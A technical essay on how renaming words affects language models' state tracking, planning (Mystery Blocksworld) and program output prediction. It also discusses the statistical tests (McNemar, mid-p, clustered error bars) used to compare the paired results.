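McNemar's test is the standard choice for right-or-wrong scores. It ignores the sequences that the model gets right in both versions or wrong in both. Write $b$ for the number it gets right only with familiar names and $c$ for the number it gets right only with invented ones. The test statistic, as given in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), is

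$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}.$$

Two made-up sets of results show why the pairs matter. Both have 18 of 50 sequences right with familiar names and 26 of 50 with invented ones, which gives 36 and 52 percent:

| | Both right | Only familiar right ($b$) | Only invented right ($c$) | Both wrong | $\chi^2$ | $p$-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores tend to agree | 14 | 4 | 12 | 20 | 4.0 | 0.046 |
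| Scores nearly unrelated | 9 | 9 | 17 | 15 | 2.5 | 0.12 |

The $p$-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if renaming had no effect. The first set of results would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 and the second would not. We can't tell from the two percentages alone which set is closer to what happened with ChatGPT.

The formula is an approximation that works less well when $b+c$ is small. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares tests on small evaluations and recommends a variant called mid-p for right-or-wrong data. Mid-p computes exact probabilities but counts the observed result at half weight. It gives a p-value of 0.049 for the first row of the table, barely under the threshold.

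Pairing can greatly reduce the number of questions needed. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard. The unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired test (range 1.33 to 5.39). The median reduction would bring the 147 sequences down to about 70. However, a model's results on two versions of a question may agree more or less closely than two models' results on the same question, which is what those figures compare.

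The standard error for State-EM also has to account for correlated errors within each answer. Fifty sequences with 20 values each make 1,000 values. At 95 percent accuracy, treating them as independent gives a standard error of 0.7 points, but if the errors within an answer have a correlation of 0.2, the correct figure is about 1.5 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for such clustered data and recommends question-level differences for comparisons. For a renaming test, that means calculating State-EM for each sequence in both versions, subtracting, and analyzing the 50 differences. The paper also suggests sampling several answers to each question to reduce the noise from the model's randomness.

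### Following errors from step to step

A gap is easier to interpret if the tester knows what kind of mistake produced it. Yang and Ettinger asked ChatGPT for all 20 values after every step and compared each answer with the one before. For a value that the step should have left alone, there are four possibilities:

| Previous answer | New answer | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Maintained correctness |
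| Wrong | Wrong | Retained error |
| Right | Wrong | Hallucinated update |
| Wrong | Right | Accidental correctness |

They call a retained error a "dirty read", a term from databases. A correct update occurs when a step mentions a box or key and the model correctly reports its new value.

Suppose a step is "Open jqC-3 and retrieve bsS-2". If the model changes its report of jqC-5 from closed to open, that is a hallucinated update. If it still reports jqC-5 as open one step later, that is a retained error. If it then returns to the right answer for no reason, State-EM rises even though the model hasn't tracked anything.

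As the sequences got longer, most of the growth in errors came from values that should not have changed. Hallucinated updates and retained errors became more common, and maintained correctness fell much more steeply than correct updates did. Yang and Ettinger conclude that ChatGPT lacked a persistent memory for the state.

Even a low rate of such errors can sharply lower Step-EM in a world like this. Each step leaves 18 values unchanged. If the model has a 1 percent chance of wrongly flipping each one, about 17 percent of steps will contain at least one hallucinated update.

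The word "retained" may mislead here. The description of the experiment suggests that each query was a fresh prompt without ChatGPT's earlier answers. If so, ChatGPT made the same mistake again without seeing its earlier answer. Yang and Ettinger also expect some of the agreement between steps to be chance, since there are only two possible values.

The published breakdown covers only invented names with two worked steps, so it doesn't show how renaming changes the mixture of errors. Comparing the errors with and without renaming would help identify what the model finds difficult. If invented functors mainly reduce correct updates, the model is probably having trouble connecting the action with the new name. If they mainly increase hallucinated updates in untouched boxes, it is more likely having trouble keeping or writing out a long list.

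#### Starting partway through

Yang and Ettinger ran their test with shortened sequences, in which the resulting state replaces the early steps, for both familiar and invented names.

ChatGPT did better with the shortened sequences in all four comparisons. These are the Step-EM scores:

| Names | Worked steps | Full sequence | Shortened sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Two | 22% | 46% |
| Invented | Two | 19% | 48% |
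| Familiar | Five | 36% | 60% |
| Invented | Five | 52% | 54% |

In three of the four rows, Step-EM rose by 24 points or more.

The test also shows how easily a gap can change. With five worked steps, the version with invented names scored 16 points higher on full sequences and 6 points lower on shortened ones. If only one kind of sequence had been tested, the conclusion about the effect of renaming would have depended on which kind it was.

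*Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) makes a similar comparison for AI agents that work from long records. It defines a horizon by the gap between reading the current state and reading the log of changes, whereas SitTest tests the effect of replacing part of the log with the state.

### Splitting a score into context and prior

Right-or-wrong scores ignore how much probability a model gives the right answer, so 51 percent earns the same mark as 99 percent. If the probabilities are available, a tester can measure how much a word's usual meaning changes them, even when the change is too small to cause a mistake.

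*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) did this for a simpler task than state tracking. Each prompt contains twelve short sentences, each followed by a label for its class, and then a new sentence for the model to label. Gao and Gao wrote each prompt in four versions, with arbitrary labels (foo and bar), with rare words, with natural labels such as "animal" and "food", and with the natural labels swapped, so that sentences about animals are labeled "food".

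The margin measures how much more probable the model makes the right label than the wrong one. It is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong label, measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A margin of 0 means that the model gives both labels the same probability, and a margin of 2 means that it gives the right label about seven times the probability of the wrong one.

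With natural labels, the examples and the meaning of the words point to the same answer. With exchanged labels, they point in opposite directions. If $C$ is the pull of the context and $P$ the pull of the prior, the two margins are

$$M_{\text{natural}} = C + P, \qquad M_{\text{exchanged}} = C - P,$$

and therefore

$$C = \frac{M_{\text{natural}} + M_{\text{exchanged}}}{2}, \qquad P = \frac{M_{\text{natural}} - M_{\text{exchanged}}}{2}.$$

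These are the results for four sizes of the Qwen3 base model, in nats. (A size of 8B means eight billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training.)

| Size | Natural labels | Exchanged labels | Context part $C$ | Prior part $P$ | Arbitrary labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 0.32 |
| 1.7B | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 | 0.87 |
| 4B | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 | 1.62 |
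| 8B | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 | 2.43 |

In the smallest model, the prior and context parts are about equal, so swapping the labels leaves it with no preference. Both parts grow with model size, but the context part grows faster, and the 8B model favours the correct label even when that label's usual meaning conflicts with the context. Instruction tuning didn't shift the balance toward context. In the instruction-tuned 4B model, both parts were about 2.5 times as large as in the base model, and the ratio of prior to context went from 0.88 to 0.92.

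The last column is directly relevant to renaming. If arbitrary labels only removed the prior, their margin should equal $C$, but it is smaller at every size. For the 8B model, the gap between natural and arbitrary labels is 4.31 nats. The prior accounts for 2.85 of these, and something else accounts for the other 1.5 or so, about a third of the gap. Gao and Gao found that more of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text, help to copy a familiar word into the answer than help to copy an arbitrary one. A familiar word is therefore easier to use as a label, even apart from any hint its meaning gives.

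Any two numbers can be written as a sum and a difference, so the split is only meaningful if the prior adds roughly the same amount regardless of the examples. Gao and Gao found some evidence for this inside the models. When they kept only the attention heads they had identified as matching the new sentence to the examples, and some related heads, most or all of the context part survived in three models. The prior part largely entered through other components. But these experiments cover two classes, short sentences and models of up to 8B parameters, and nobody knows whether the parts stay so separate over a long series of state changes.

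To apply the method to the two-box world, a tester would give the prompt once with OPENED defined in the usual way and once with True and False exchanged, and record the probabilities of True and False after "OPENED(BOX-1)=". If the margin for the correct answer were 3 nats in the usual version and 1 nat in the exchanged version, the context part would be 2 and the prior part 1. Half the questions should have True as the right answer and half False, because otherwise a general preference for writing True would be counted in the prior part. Repeating the pair of prompts with an invented functor would show how much of the prior part comes from the word OPENED.

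### What newer models score

ChatGPT's SitTest scores from 2023 are outdated, and even at the time they were a poor guide to other models. With two worked steps, replacing all the names left ChatGPT's State-EM at 92 percent but lowered the score of text-davinci-003, a related model, from 96 to 88 percent.

Models soon improved on short tasks. In tests by Rezaee and colleagues, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell close to chance after one or two updates, but GPT-4o was right at least 90 percent of the time through ten updates on all three tasks. It did this with or without an instruction to show its reasoning, though it often wrote out its reasoning even without one.

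Models still do poorly on longer and more complicated tasks. *Multi-Constraint State Tracking with Negation* (Sar, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on stories about people who move around and handle objects. Some sentences describe actions that did not happen, such as "Emma does not place the book on the shelf", and the model must leave the state unchanged. At the hardest level, with up to 25 actions, accuracy fell below 35 percent even for the strongest models, while people scored 86.7 percent. Negated actions alone reduced accuracy by 23 to 32 percent. The prompts contained no worked reasoning, which may have put the models at a disadvantage.

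Yen and colleagues tested GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and other recent models on inputs of 512,000 tokens. The models were nearly perfect at finding a stated fact. But when they had to track swapped cups, piles of coins or orders in a market, many did no better than simple strategies such as guessing or repeating the starting state. The researchers told the models not to use code. Each score comes from only 50 samples, so small differences between models mean little.

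The most recent results come from StateBench, the benchmark in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026). It sorts tasks into four levels by the kind of change they involve:

| Level | Kind of change | Equivalent with boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A value is set once and then stays | Boxes open and never close |
| 2 | A new value replaces the old one | Boxes open and close |
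| 3 | The new value depends on the old one | A button opens a closed box and closes an open one |
| 4 | Two variables swap values | Two boxes exchange their contents |

Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna all did well on the first two levels. On the third and fourth, their performance fell to chance once inputs reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

StateBench presents every sequence in six formats, including computer code, spreadsheet cells, painted cubes and people in rooms. The format greatly affected the scores of smaller pretrained models. On level 1, some scored close to perfect in one format and close to chance when the same sequences were written as spreadsheet instructions. The formats differ in much more than the names they use, so this is not a renaming test, but it does mean that a gap measured in one format may not hold in another.

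SitTest belongs to level 1 because its boxes open and never close. Current models would probably get nearly everything right in both versions, leaving almost no gap to measure. A renaming test for these models needs long sequences with buttons or swaps, so that they make some mistakes even with familiar words.

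## Renaming in planning problems

In a planning problem, the prompt describes a starting state, a goal and the rules for each action, and the model has to find a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. SitTest's prompts, by contrast, list every action, and the model only has to report the result. Researchers have run renaming experiments on planning problems with models from GPT-3 to some released in 2026, so the results show how the gap has changed over time.

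### Blocksworld

Blocksworld is a classic planning problem about rearranging stacks of blocks on a table. A single hand can pick up a block from the table, put it back down, stack it on another block or unstack it from one.

Each action has preconditions, which must be true beforehand, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. The hand can pick up a block only if the block is on the table, nothing is on top of it (the block is "clear") and the hand is empty. Afterwards the hand is holding the block, and all three preconditions are false.

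A plan is executable if the preconditions of every action hold when that action is taken. It is valid if it is executable and reaches the goal. In the notation of the two-box example, the preconditions of $a_t$ must hold in $s_{t-1}$, and the goal must hold in $s_T$. This can't be checked from the starting state alone, because a block that was clear at the start may have another block on top of it by step six.

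Suppose that the red block is on the blue one, the yellow block is on the orange one, and the goal is to have orange on red. The shortest plan has four steps. (The second column gives the same plan in the renamed version described below, where the red, blue, orange and yellow blocks are objects a, b, c and d.)

| Plain version | Renamed version | State of the moved block afterwards |
|---|---|---|
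| Unstack yellow from orange | Feast d from c | Yellow is in the hand, so orange is clear |
| Put down yellow | Succumb d | Yellow is on the table, so the hand is empty |
| Pick up orange | Attack c | Orange is in the hand |
| Stack orange on red | Overcome c from a | Orange is on red |

A model that loses track of the blocks will eventually choose an action that the rules forbid. But planning also involves searching for a good sequence of actions, so a model can fail even if it tracks the state perfectly. All the studies in this section checked plans by simulating them, so any valid plan counted, even if it differed from the reference answer.

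### Mystery Blocksworld

Drew McDermott, who had proposed renaming UNDERSTAND to G0034, used a similar idea in the 1998 International Planning Competition. He included problems with disguised names to check that the competing programs worked from the rules alone. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues applied the same test to language models in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023). They made two versions of their disguised domain, Mystery Blocksworld, one with misleading words and one with random strings.

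This is the pick-up action in all three vocabularies:

| | Plain | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Pick up | Attack | 1jpkithdyjmlikck |
| Preconditions | Clear | Province | aqcjuuehivl8auwt |
| | On the table | Planet | 51nbwlachmfartjn |
| | Hand empty | Harmony | 3covmuy4yrjthijd |
| Becomes true | Holding | Pain | gk5asm3f7u1fekpj |

In every version, the three preconditions become false after the action. "On top of" becomes "Craves", so the goal in the example is that object c craves object a.

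The renamed prompts don't explain that Attack means "pick up", but the rules are complete without that explanation because they state exactly when each action is allowed and what it changes. The misleading words also differ from a reversed definition, such as OPENED meaning "not open", because the word "Attack" doesn't suggest a particular wrong plan.

To a symbolic planner, as to the simple program that solves SitTest, the three versions are the same problem. Fast Downward, a widely used planner, solved all 600 test problems in each version and took 0.265 seconds on average every time, as Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) found in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*

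### From GPT-3 to o1-preview

The following results are historical, since much stronger models have replaced all the models tested. The table combines the two studies and gives the number of valid plans out of 600. The problems have three to five blocks and take at most 16 steps to solve.

| Model | Worked examples | Plain | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
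| InstructGPT-3 | 1 | 41 | 14 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 206 | 26 | 12 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 346 | 19 | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0 | 376 | 5 | – |
| o1-preview | 0 | 587 | 317 | 224 |

Models of the GPT-3 generation could hardly plan even with ordinary words, so renaming could lower their scores only slightly. GPT-4 was the first model in the table to score substantially with ordinary words, and its score dropped by nearly its full value when the words were replaced. Of 50 people who each tried one problem with ordinary words, 39 found a valid plan. None of them tried a renamed problem, so the study doesn't show how much harder renaming would make the task for people.

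On the four-block example above, GPT-4 reached the goal in six steps when given plain words and a request to write out the state at each step. With the misleading words and the same request, it began by attacking object d, which means picking up the yellow block from the table. It justified this by listing "planet object d" as true, meaning that the yellow block was on the table. But the yellow block was on the orange one, and the prompt had listed only b and c as planets.

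With random strings, GPT-4 used the four correct action names in the correct order, but with the wrong objects. The worked example in the prompt had used the same four names in the same order, so GPT-4 may have copied that pattern and filled in new objects. Kim and Schuster's requirements for a fair test rule out this shortcut.

Two further experiments show that GPT-4's plans for renamed problems were usually not close to correct. Valmeekam and colleagues took 50 problems that GPT-4 had failed in each version and had a checking program point out its errors for up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 corrected 41 of the plain plans but only 5 of the misleading-word plans. They also gave GPT-4's plans to LPG, a planner that repairs faulty plans. LPG needed an average of 8.9 search steps for the plain problems and 16.1 for the renamed ones, compared with 15.8 when it started from an empty plan.

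#### Did only the names change?

The comparison is flawed because the plain and renamed prompts also phrase the rules differently. The plain prompt describes picking up blocks in ordinary sentences and says that a block is clear if no other block is on top of it. The renamed prompt lists the facts that must be true before each action and the facts that change afterwards. Some of the drop could therefore come from the phrasing rather than the renaming.

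The same study also compares the two versions in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal notation for planning problems. This comparison is cleaner because the rules have the same layout whatever the names are. Without a worked example, GPT-4 solved 106 of 600 plain problems and 3 of those with misleading words.

*On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (Huang and Zhang, 2024) removed the flaw from the English version by rewriting plain Blocksworld in the style of the renamed prompt. GPT-4o, a later version of GPT-4, then solved 33 of 100 plain problems and none of the 100 renamed ones. Together, these comparisons leave little doubt that the names mattered a great deal.

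Huang and Zhang also asked GPT-4o to translate the English description into PDDL and leave the planning to a solver. This produced correct plans for 60 of the plain problems and 70 of the renamed ones. Much like the comprehension checks for ThonPy and base 9, the translation task requires a model to take in the rules without having to apply them over many steps. GPT-4o could usually state the rules for Attack and Feast correctly, so its failure to plan with them must mostly have come later, when it had to track their effects or search for a plan. (Even telling GPT-4 how to translate the misleading words back into blocks raised its score only to 10 percent, according to Valmeekam and colleagues.)

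#### The first reasoning model

OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model released in September 2024, solved 97.8 percent of the plain problems, 52.8 percent of the misleading-word problems and 37.3 percent of the random-string problems. No earlier model had reached 5 percent on the misleading-word problems with the standard prompts in the table, though GPT-4 had solved 9 percent when the prompt asked it to write out the state at each step.

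Random strings were harder than words that suggest the wrong thing, but the two conditions differed in several ways, any of which could explain part of the 15-point difference. The random strings were 16 characters long, so they probably took up many more tokens than a word such as "Attack". Valmeekam and colleagues also wrote the random-string problems in a new prompt format. Finally, the misleading words had been public for some time and might have been in o1-preview's training data, which is why the researchers drew fresh strings.

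Renaming also slowed o1-preview. On average, it took 40 seconds for a plain problem, 83 seconds with misleading words and 111 seconds with random strings. It wrongly called 11.5 percent of solvable random-string problems impossible, but none of the plain ones.

Misleading words can also trigger safety filters. Gemini 1.5 Pro returned no plans for the misleading-word problems because its safety filter blocked the prompts as possibly dangerous. If a scoring program had counted the blocked answers as wrong plans, the missing plans would have looked like a planning failure. Words such as "Attack" and "Pain" are therefore a poor choice for a test meant to measure reasoning.

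### Larger problems and newer models

By 2026 the best models could plan about as well with random strings as with ordinary words. The main evidence comes from Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp's *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), which was later revised to include models from 2026. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition, including Blocksworld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, an elevator that carries passengers, and robots that paint floor tiles. Some of the Blocksworld problems have hundreds of blocks.

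The models received each problem in PDDL, with two worked examples from other domains. In the renamed condition, random strings replaced the names of all actions, objects and predicates (properties and relations, such as "clear" in Blocksworld). Each model had one attempt at each problem and could not use tools.

| Solver | Familiar words (of 360) | Random strings (of 360) | Gap in points | Share of score lost |
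|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 3.9 | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 8.3 | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 14.7 | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 5.3 | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 17.8 | 41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 5.6 | 100% |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 0 | 0% |

Scorpion Maidu, a symbolic planner that won a track of the 2023 competition, had 30 minutes per problem on an ordinary processor. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than Scorpion Maidu when the problems used familiar words, and came within three problems of it when they used random strings.

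The last two columns can give opposite impressions. GPT-4.1 has a smaller gap in points than GPT-5, but only because it produced so few correct plans to begin with. The share lost is more informative when models have very different starting scores.

If the two conditions were separate samples, GPT-5's gap would be about four standard errors and DeepSeek-R1's about five, so both are clearly real. Gemini 3.1 Pro's gap would be only 1.1 standard errors. A paired comparison might still show that renaming lowers its accuracy, but the effect is evidently small.

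Renaming changed the length of Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning more than its accuracy. With random names, the model wrote substantially more reasoning and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. As with o1-preview, accuracy alone understates the effect of renaming. The accuracy gap would probably have been larger with a tighter limit on reasoning.

#### Recognising a disguised problem

Corrêa and colleagues could read the Gemini models' reasoning and found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised a disguised domain from its structure. For example, it might notice that a set of rules with meaningless names described pushing boxes around a grid and conclude that the problem was Sokoban. It consistently recognised Blocksworld, Sokoban, the tile-painting domain and a delivery domain called Transport, but never the other four.

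If a model still recognises Sokoban after all the familiar names are replaced, it can use what it learned about Sokoban in training, so renaming doesn't remove the prior. If Gemini 3.1 Pro depended on this recognition, its score should have fallen much further in the domains it didn't recognise.

| Domains | Familiar words (of 180) | Random strings (of 180) |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised | 104 | 97 |
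| Not recognised | 141 | 134 |

After renaming, the model solved seven fewer problems in the domains it recognised and seven fewer in those it didn't. Recognition therefore doesn't explain why the overall score held up, although the comparison is imperfect because the two groups contain different domains. One of the unrecognised domains was so easy that the model solved all 45 problems with familiar words. The changes within single domains are too small to interpret. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved seven fewer tile-painting problems after renaming but four more delivery problems, and Gemini 3 Pro solved four more Blocksworld problems.

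The long plans are also evidence about state tracking. The newer models found valid plans with more than 200 steps, and a single forbidden action would have made such a plan invalid. If each step independently had a 0.99 probability of being right, a 200-step plan would be valid only 13 percent of the time.

But some strategies reduce how much tracking a plan requires. In Blocksworld, Gemini often moved every block to the table first and then built the goal from scratch. Once all the blocks are on the table, the state is simple, whatever it was at the beginning. A high planning score therefore doesn't show that a model could report the state correctly after an arbitrary sequence of actions, as SitTest and the Boxes task require.

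### Replacing the names a few at a time

The experiments so far replaced either all the names or none. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) varied the share of names they replaced. They tested the open model Qwen 2.5-72B on 40 Blocksworld problems, each written in five versions, with 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the predicate and action names changed to placeholders such as pred7 and act3. The rules and the shortest solutions stayed the same.

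A program simulated each plan and accepted it only if every action was allowed and the plan reached the goal. It also rejected any plan that used an action name missing from the renamed rules.

| Names replaced | Valid plans | 95% confidence interval | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% | 52.0–79.9% | 0% |
| 25% | 62.5% | 47.0–75.8% | 0% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 32.9–62.5% | 0% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 24.2–53.0% | 0% |
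| 100% | 40.0% | 26.3–55.4% | 0% |

Unlike Gemini 1.5 Pro, which left some problems unanswered, Qwen always attempted a plan, so refusals can't explain its decline. Debnath and colleagues report that malformed and forbidden actions became more common as the share of new names grew.

The percentages correspond to 27, 25, 19, 15 and 16 solved problems. The first and last rows differ by 2.6 standard errors if they are treated as separate samples, which gives a p-value of about 0.01. Their intervals barely overlap, but checking for overlap is a crude way to compare two scores.

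McNemar's test would be more suitable, since the same 40 problems appear in both rows. But the totals give only $b - c = 11$, where $b$ is the number of problems that Qwen solved only with the old names and $c$ is the number it solved only with the new ones. If renaming never helped, then $b = 11$ and $c = 0$, and the p-value is below 0.001. The least favourable split that fits the totals is $b = 24$ and $c = 13$, with a p-value of 0.07. For that split, the result would have to change on 37 of the 40 problems, which seems unlikely when the same model attempts each problem twice. The overall decline is therefore probably real.

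The shape of the decline is much less certain. Forty problems are too few to show whether unfamiliar names do little harm until their number reaches some threshold, and the last two rows differ by a single problem. Blocksworld also has only nine predicate and action names, so each row replaces just two or three more than the row above. Which names are replaced could matter as much as how many.

In a second set of results in the same paper, however, the same model solved 30 percent of plain Blocksworld problems and 35 percent of Mystery Blocksworld problems, again with 40 of each. The difference is only two problems, and Debnath and colleagues generated the two sets separately, so the comparison doesn't pair each problem with its renamed version. The plain score of 30 percent is harder to reconcile with the 67.5 percent in the graded experiment. The graded score may be higher partly because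 that experiment used only problems that a limited search could solve, which excludes many of the hardest ones.

The set-up may also have affected the size of the drop. Qwen 2.5-72B is an older model that doesn't reason at length before answering, and Debnath and colleagues limited its output to 2,048 tokens. Since unfamiliar names made o1-preview and Gemini 3.1 Pro work longer, this limit could lower scores most in the renamed conditions. The published prompt for Mystery Blocksworld could instead make renaming seem less harmful than it is. It still contains the comment "Blocks planning domain" and names the domain "mystery-blocks", which could help a model recognize the original problem.

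The experiment is good evidence that names affected how well this model planned, because the problems were otherwise identical. It provides little evidence about how renaming affects current reasoning models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's results suggest that their losses can be much smaller.

### A planner that went back to the old names

The largest gap comes from a model trained specifically to plan. In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024) fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a small open model, on written planning problems and their solutions. (Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples.) The training set had 4,000 problems in each of eight domains, including Blocksworld.

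The model then produced valid plans for 98.5 percent of new Blocksworld problems of similar length, but for only 13.5 percent of problems that required 17 to 32 steps, longer than any in its training. When the problems used words such as Attack and Feast, none of its plans were executable, let alone valid. Unlike the prompts in the 2023 study, the plain and renamed prompts here had nearly the same sentence structure, so the style of the rules can't explain the failure.

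The model largely ignored the renamed rules and wrote actions from ordinary Blocksworld, such as "put down object 1", although neither version of the problem had an object with that name. It still did this when Huang and colleagues supplied the correct first action in the new vocabulary.

Many of these plans would have been executable in ordinary Blocksworld, but the blocks in them didn't correspond one-to-one to the objects in the prompt. So the model had not simply solved the problem and left the answer untranslated. Huang and colleagues offer the optimistic reading that the model had recognised the disguised domain as Blocksworld. But the renamed prompt opens with almost the same sentence as the plain one, with "objects" in place of "blocks", and that sentence alone may have triggered the plans the model had learned.

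The model had some success in unfamiliar domains with ordinary names. Its fine-tuning did not include the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and none of its plans solved it, but 35 percent of them obeyed the rules. After further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, it solved 12.5 percent of problems in two new domains. It still solved none of the renamed problems, even though they used the rules of Blocksworld, which it had practised thousands of times.

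Huang and colleagues used only misleading words, so it isn't clear whether random strings would have had the same effect. They also kept each domain's names fixed throughout fine-tuning, so the training didn't require the model to learn that names can change. A follow-up study could draw new names for every training problem and test whether the model then uses the rules in the prompt.

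## Renaming in program execution

Predicting a program's output is a state-tracking task because the program already contains the actions, whereas in a planning problem the model has to choose them. The state consists of the variables and their current values. Each statement is an action $a_t$, and the rules of the programming language are the update rule $u$. Running the program gives the exact output to compare with the model's prediction.

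The names that programmers choose for their variables and functions, called identifiers, normally make no difference to that answer. If `total = price + tax` becomes `var1 = var2 + var3` throughout a program, the computer still stores the same sum. It uses a name only to find the right value, as a SitTest solver uses the label BOX-2. (There are exceptions, such as programs that look up their own variables by name while running.)

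Operators such as `+` and keywords such as `while` have meanings fixed by the language, so a tester who replaces them has to define the new symbols in the prompt. Renaming operators is therefore closer to replacing OPENED and defining the new word, while renaming identifiers is like renaming boxes.

### Renaming identifiers

Le and colleagues first ran a small experiment on output prediction, using ClassEval, a set of longer Python programs with descriptive names, and LiveCodeBench, a set of solutions to competition problems. After renaming, Pass@1, the share of questions answered correctly in one attempt, fell from 85.7 to 76.1 percent on ClassEval and from 85.4 to 71.2 percent on LiveCodeBench. Pass@3, which requires only one right answer in three attempts, fell from 89.2 to 83.3 percent on ClassEval and from 97.9 to 80.1 percent on LiveCodeBench.

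For the main experiment they kept only programs with many possible paths, 37 from ClassEval and 96 from LiveCodeBench. They ran each model five times per program and asked it to reason step by step. Besides the placeholders and medical terms described earlier, they tried look-alike names, which are long strings of nearly identical characters, and misleading names, such as compute_max for a function that adds numbers up. These are the Pass@1 scores in percent:

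| Model | Original | Placeholders | Look-alikes | Medical terms | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ClassEval** | | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 76.6 | 70.2 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 92.6 | 86.4 | 87.3 | 88.2 | 83.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 90.0 | 85.5 | 69.3 | 89.8 | 88.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81.1 | 83.4 | 72.0 | 79.9 | 80.8 |
| *Average* | 85.1 | 81.4 | 75.8 | 83.3 | 81.1 |
| **LiveCodeBench** | | | | | |
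| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |
| *Average* | 90.4 | 83.5 | 76.3 | 81.1 | 87.2 |

Renaming lowered the score in 31 of 32 comparisons, but each model's four renaming strategies are compared with the same original score, so if that score was high by chance, all four would look harmful. The size of the effect is less clear, because ClassEval has only 37 programs, each worth 2.7 points, and repeated runs don't make up for the small number of programs. On LiveCodeBench, only 6 of the 16 drops reported by Le and colleagues reach ten points, although they write that nearly all models had double-digit drops.

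More surprisingly, look-alikes hurt performance by far the most on average, and misleading names hurt it the least on LiveCodeBench. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) describes an experiment in which misleading names hurt the much older CodeBERT family of models more than random strings did. Those models analysed code instead of predicting its output, which may explain the difference.

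### Memory or ordinary help?

Le and colleagues think that familiar names can trigger recall of memorised programs. In one of their examples, a model that has seen the function makeSmallestPalindrome in training may recall an output that went with it, without working through the code.

A simpler explanation is that good names help any reader. A reader who sees the word "palindrome" knows that the result should be the same backwards, even if the program is new. Distinct names also make it easier to remember which value belongs to which variable.

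To test whether models were recalling memorized outputs, Le and colleagues gave the programs new inputs that produce different outputs and counted how often a model still gave the old output. They excluded programs with only a few possible outputs, such as True and False, because a model could easily give the old output by chance. GPT-4o gave the old output for 13 LiveCodeBench samples and Llama 4 Maverick for 9. Renaming reduced both numbers, which is good evidence that these models sometimes answered from memory and that the original names helped trigger the recall.

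It is much weaker evidence that memory explains the gap. On the usual inputs, a memorised output is correct, so a renaming strategy that suppresses more memories should also cost more accuracy. On LiveCodeBench the opposite happened:

| Model | Names | Old outputs repeated | Pass@1 on usual inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Original | 13 | 82.9% |
| | Look-alikes | 5 | 68.7% |
| | Misleading | 2 | 82.3% |
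| Llama 4 Maverick | Original | 9 | 80.2% |
| | Look-alikes | 5 | 56.4% |
| | Misleading | 3 | 75.5% |

With misleading names, GPT-4o stopped repeating nearly all of the old outputs and lost less than one point. DeepSeek V3 never repeated an old output on LiveCodeBench, yet it lost 7.5 points with look-alike names. Something other than memory must account for much of the loss from renaming.

Failing to recognize a program's purpose doesn't explain the drop in output prediction well either. Le and colleagues also asked for summaries, which GPT-4o graded. After renaming, the score for GPT-4o's own summaries of whole ClassEval classes fell from 87.3 to 58.7, because the descriptive names had indicated what the code was for. But on LiveCodeBench, the four models' average fell only from about 81 to 77. Their output predictions there still got worse, even though they could describe what most of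 the programs did.

The remaining explanation is that renaming makes variables harder to keep apart. LiveCodeBench names are typically about two characters long, so replacing `n` and `i` with `var1` and `var2` removes little meaning but makes the names more alike. Look-alike names are even more similar, while misleading names are at least distinct words. The medical terms fit this explanation less well, because names like `adrenaline_fd` and `glucagon_d6` are easy to tell apart but still lowered scores by nine points on average, possibly because of their length.

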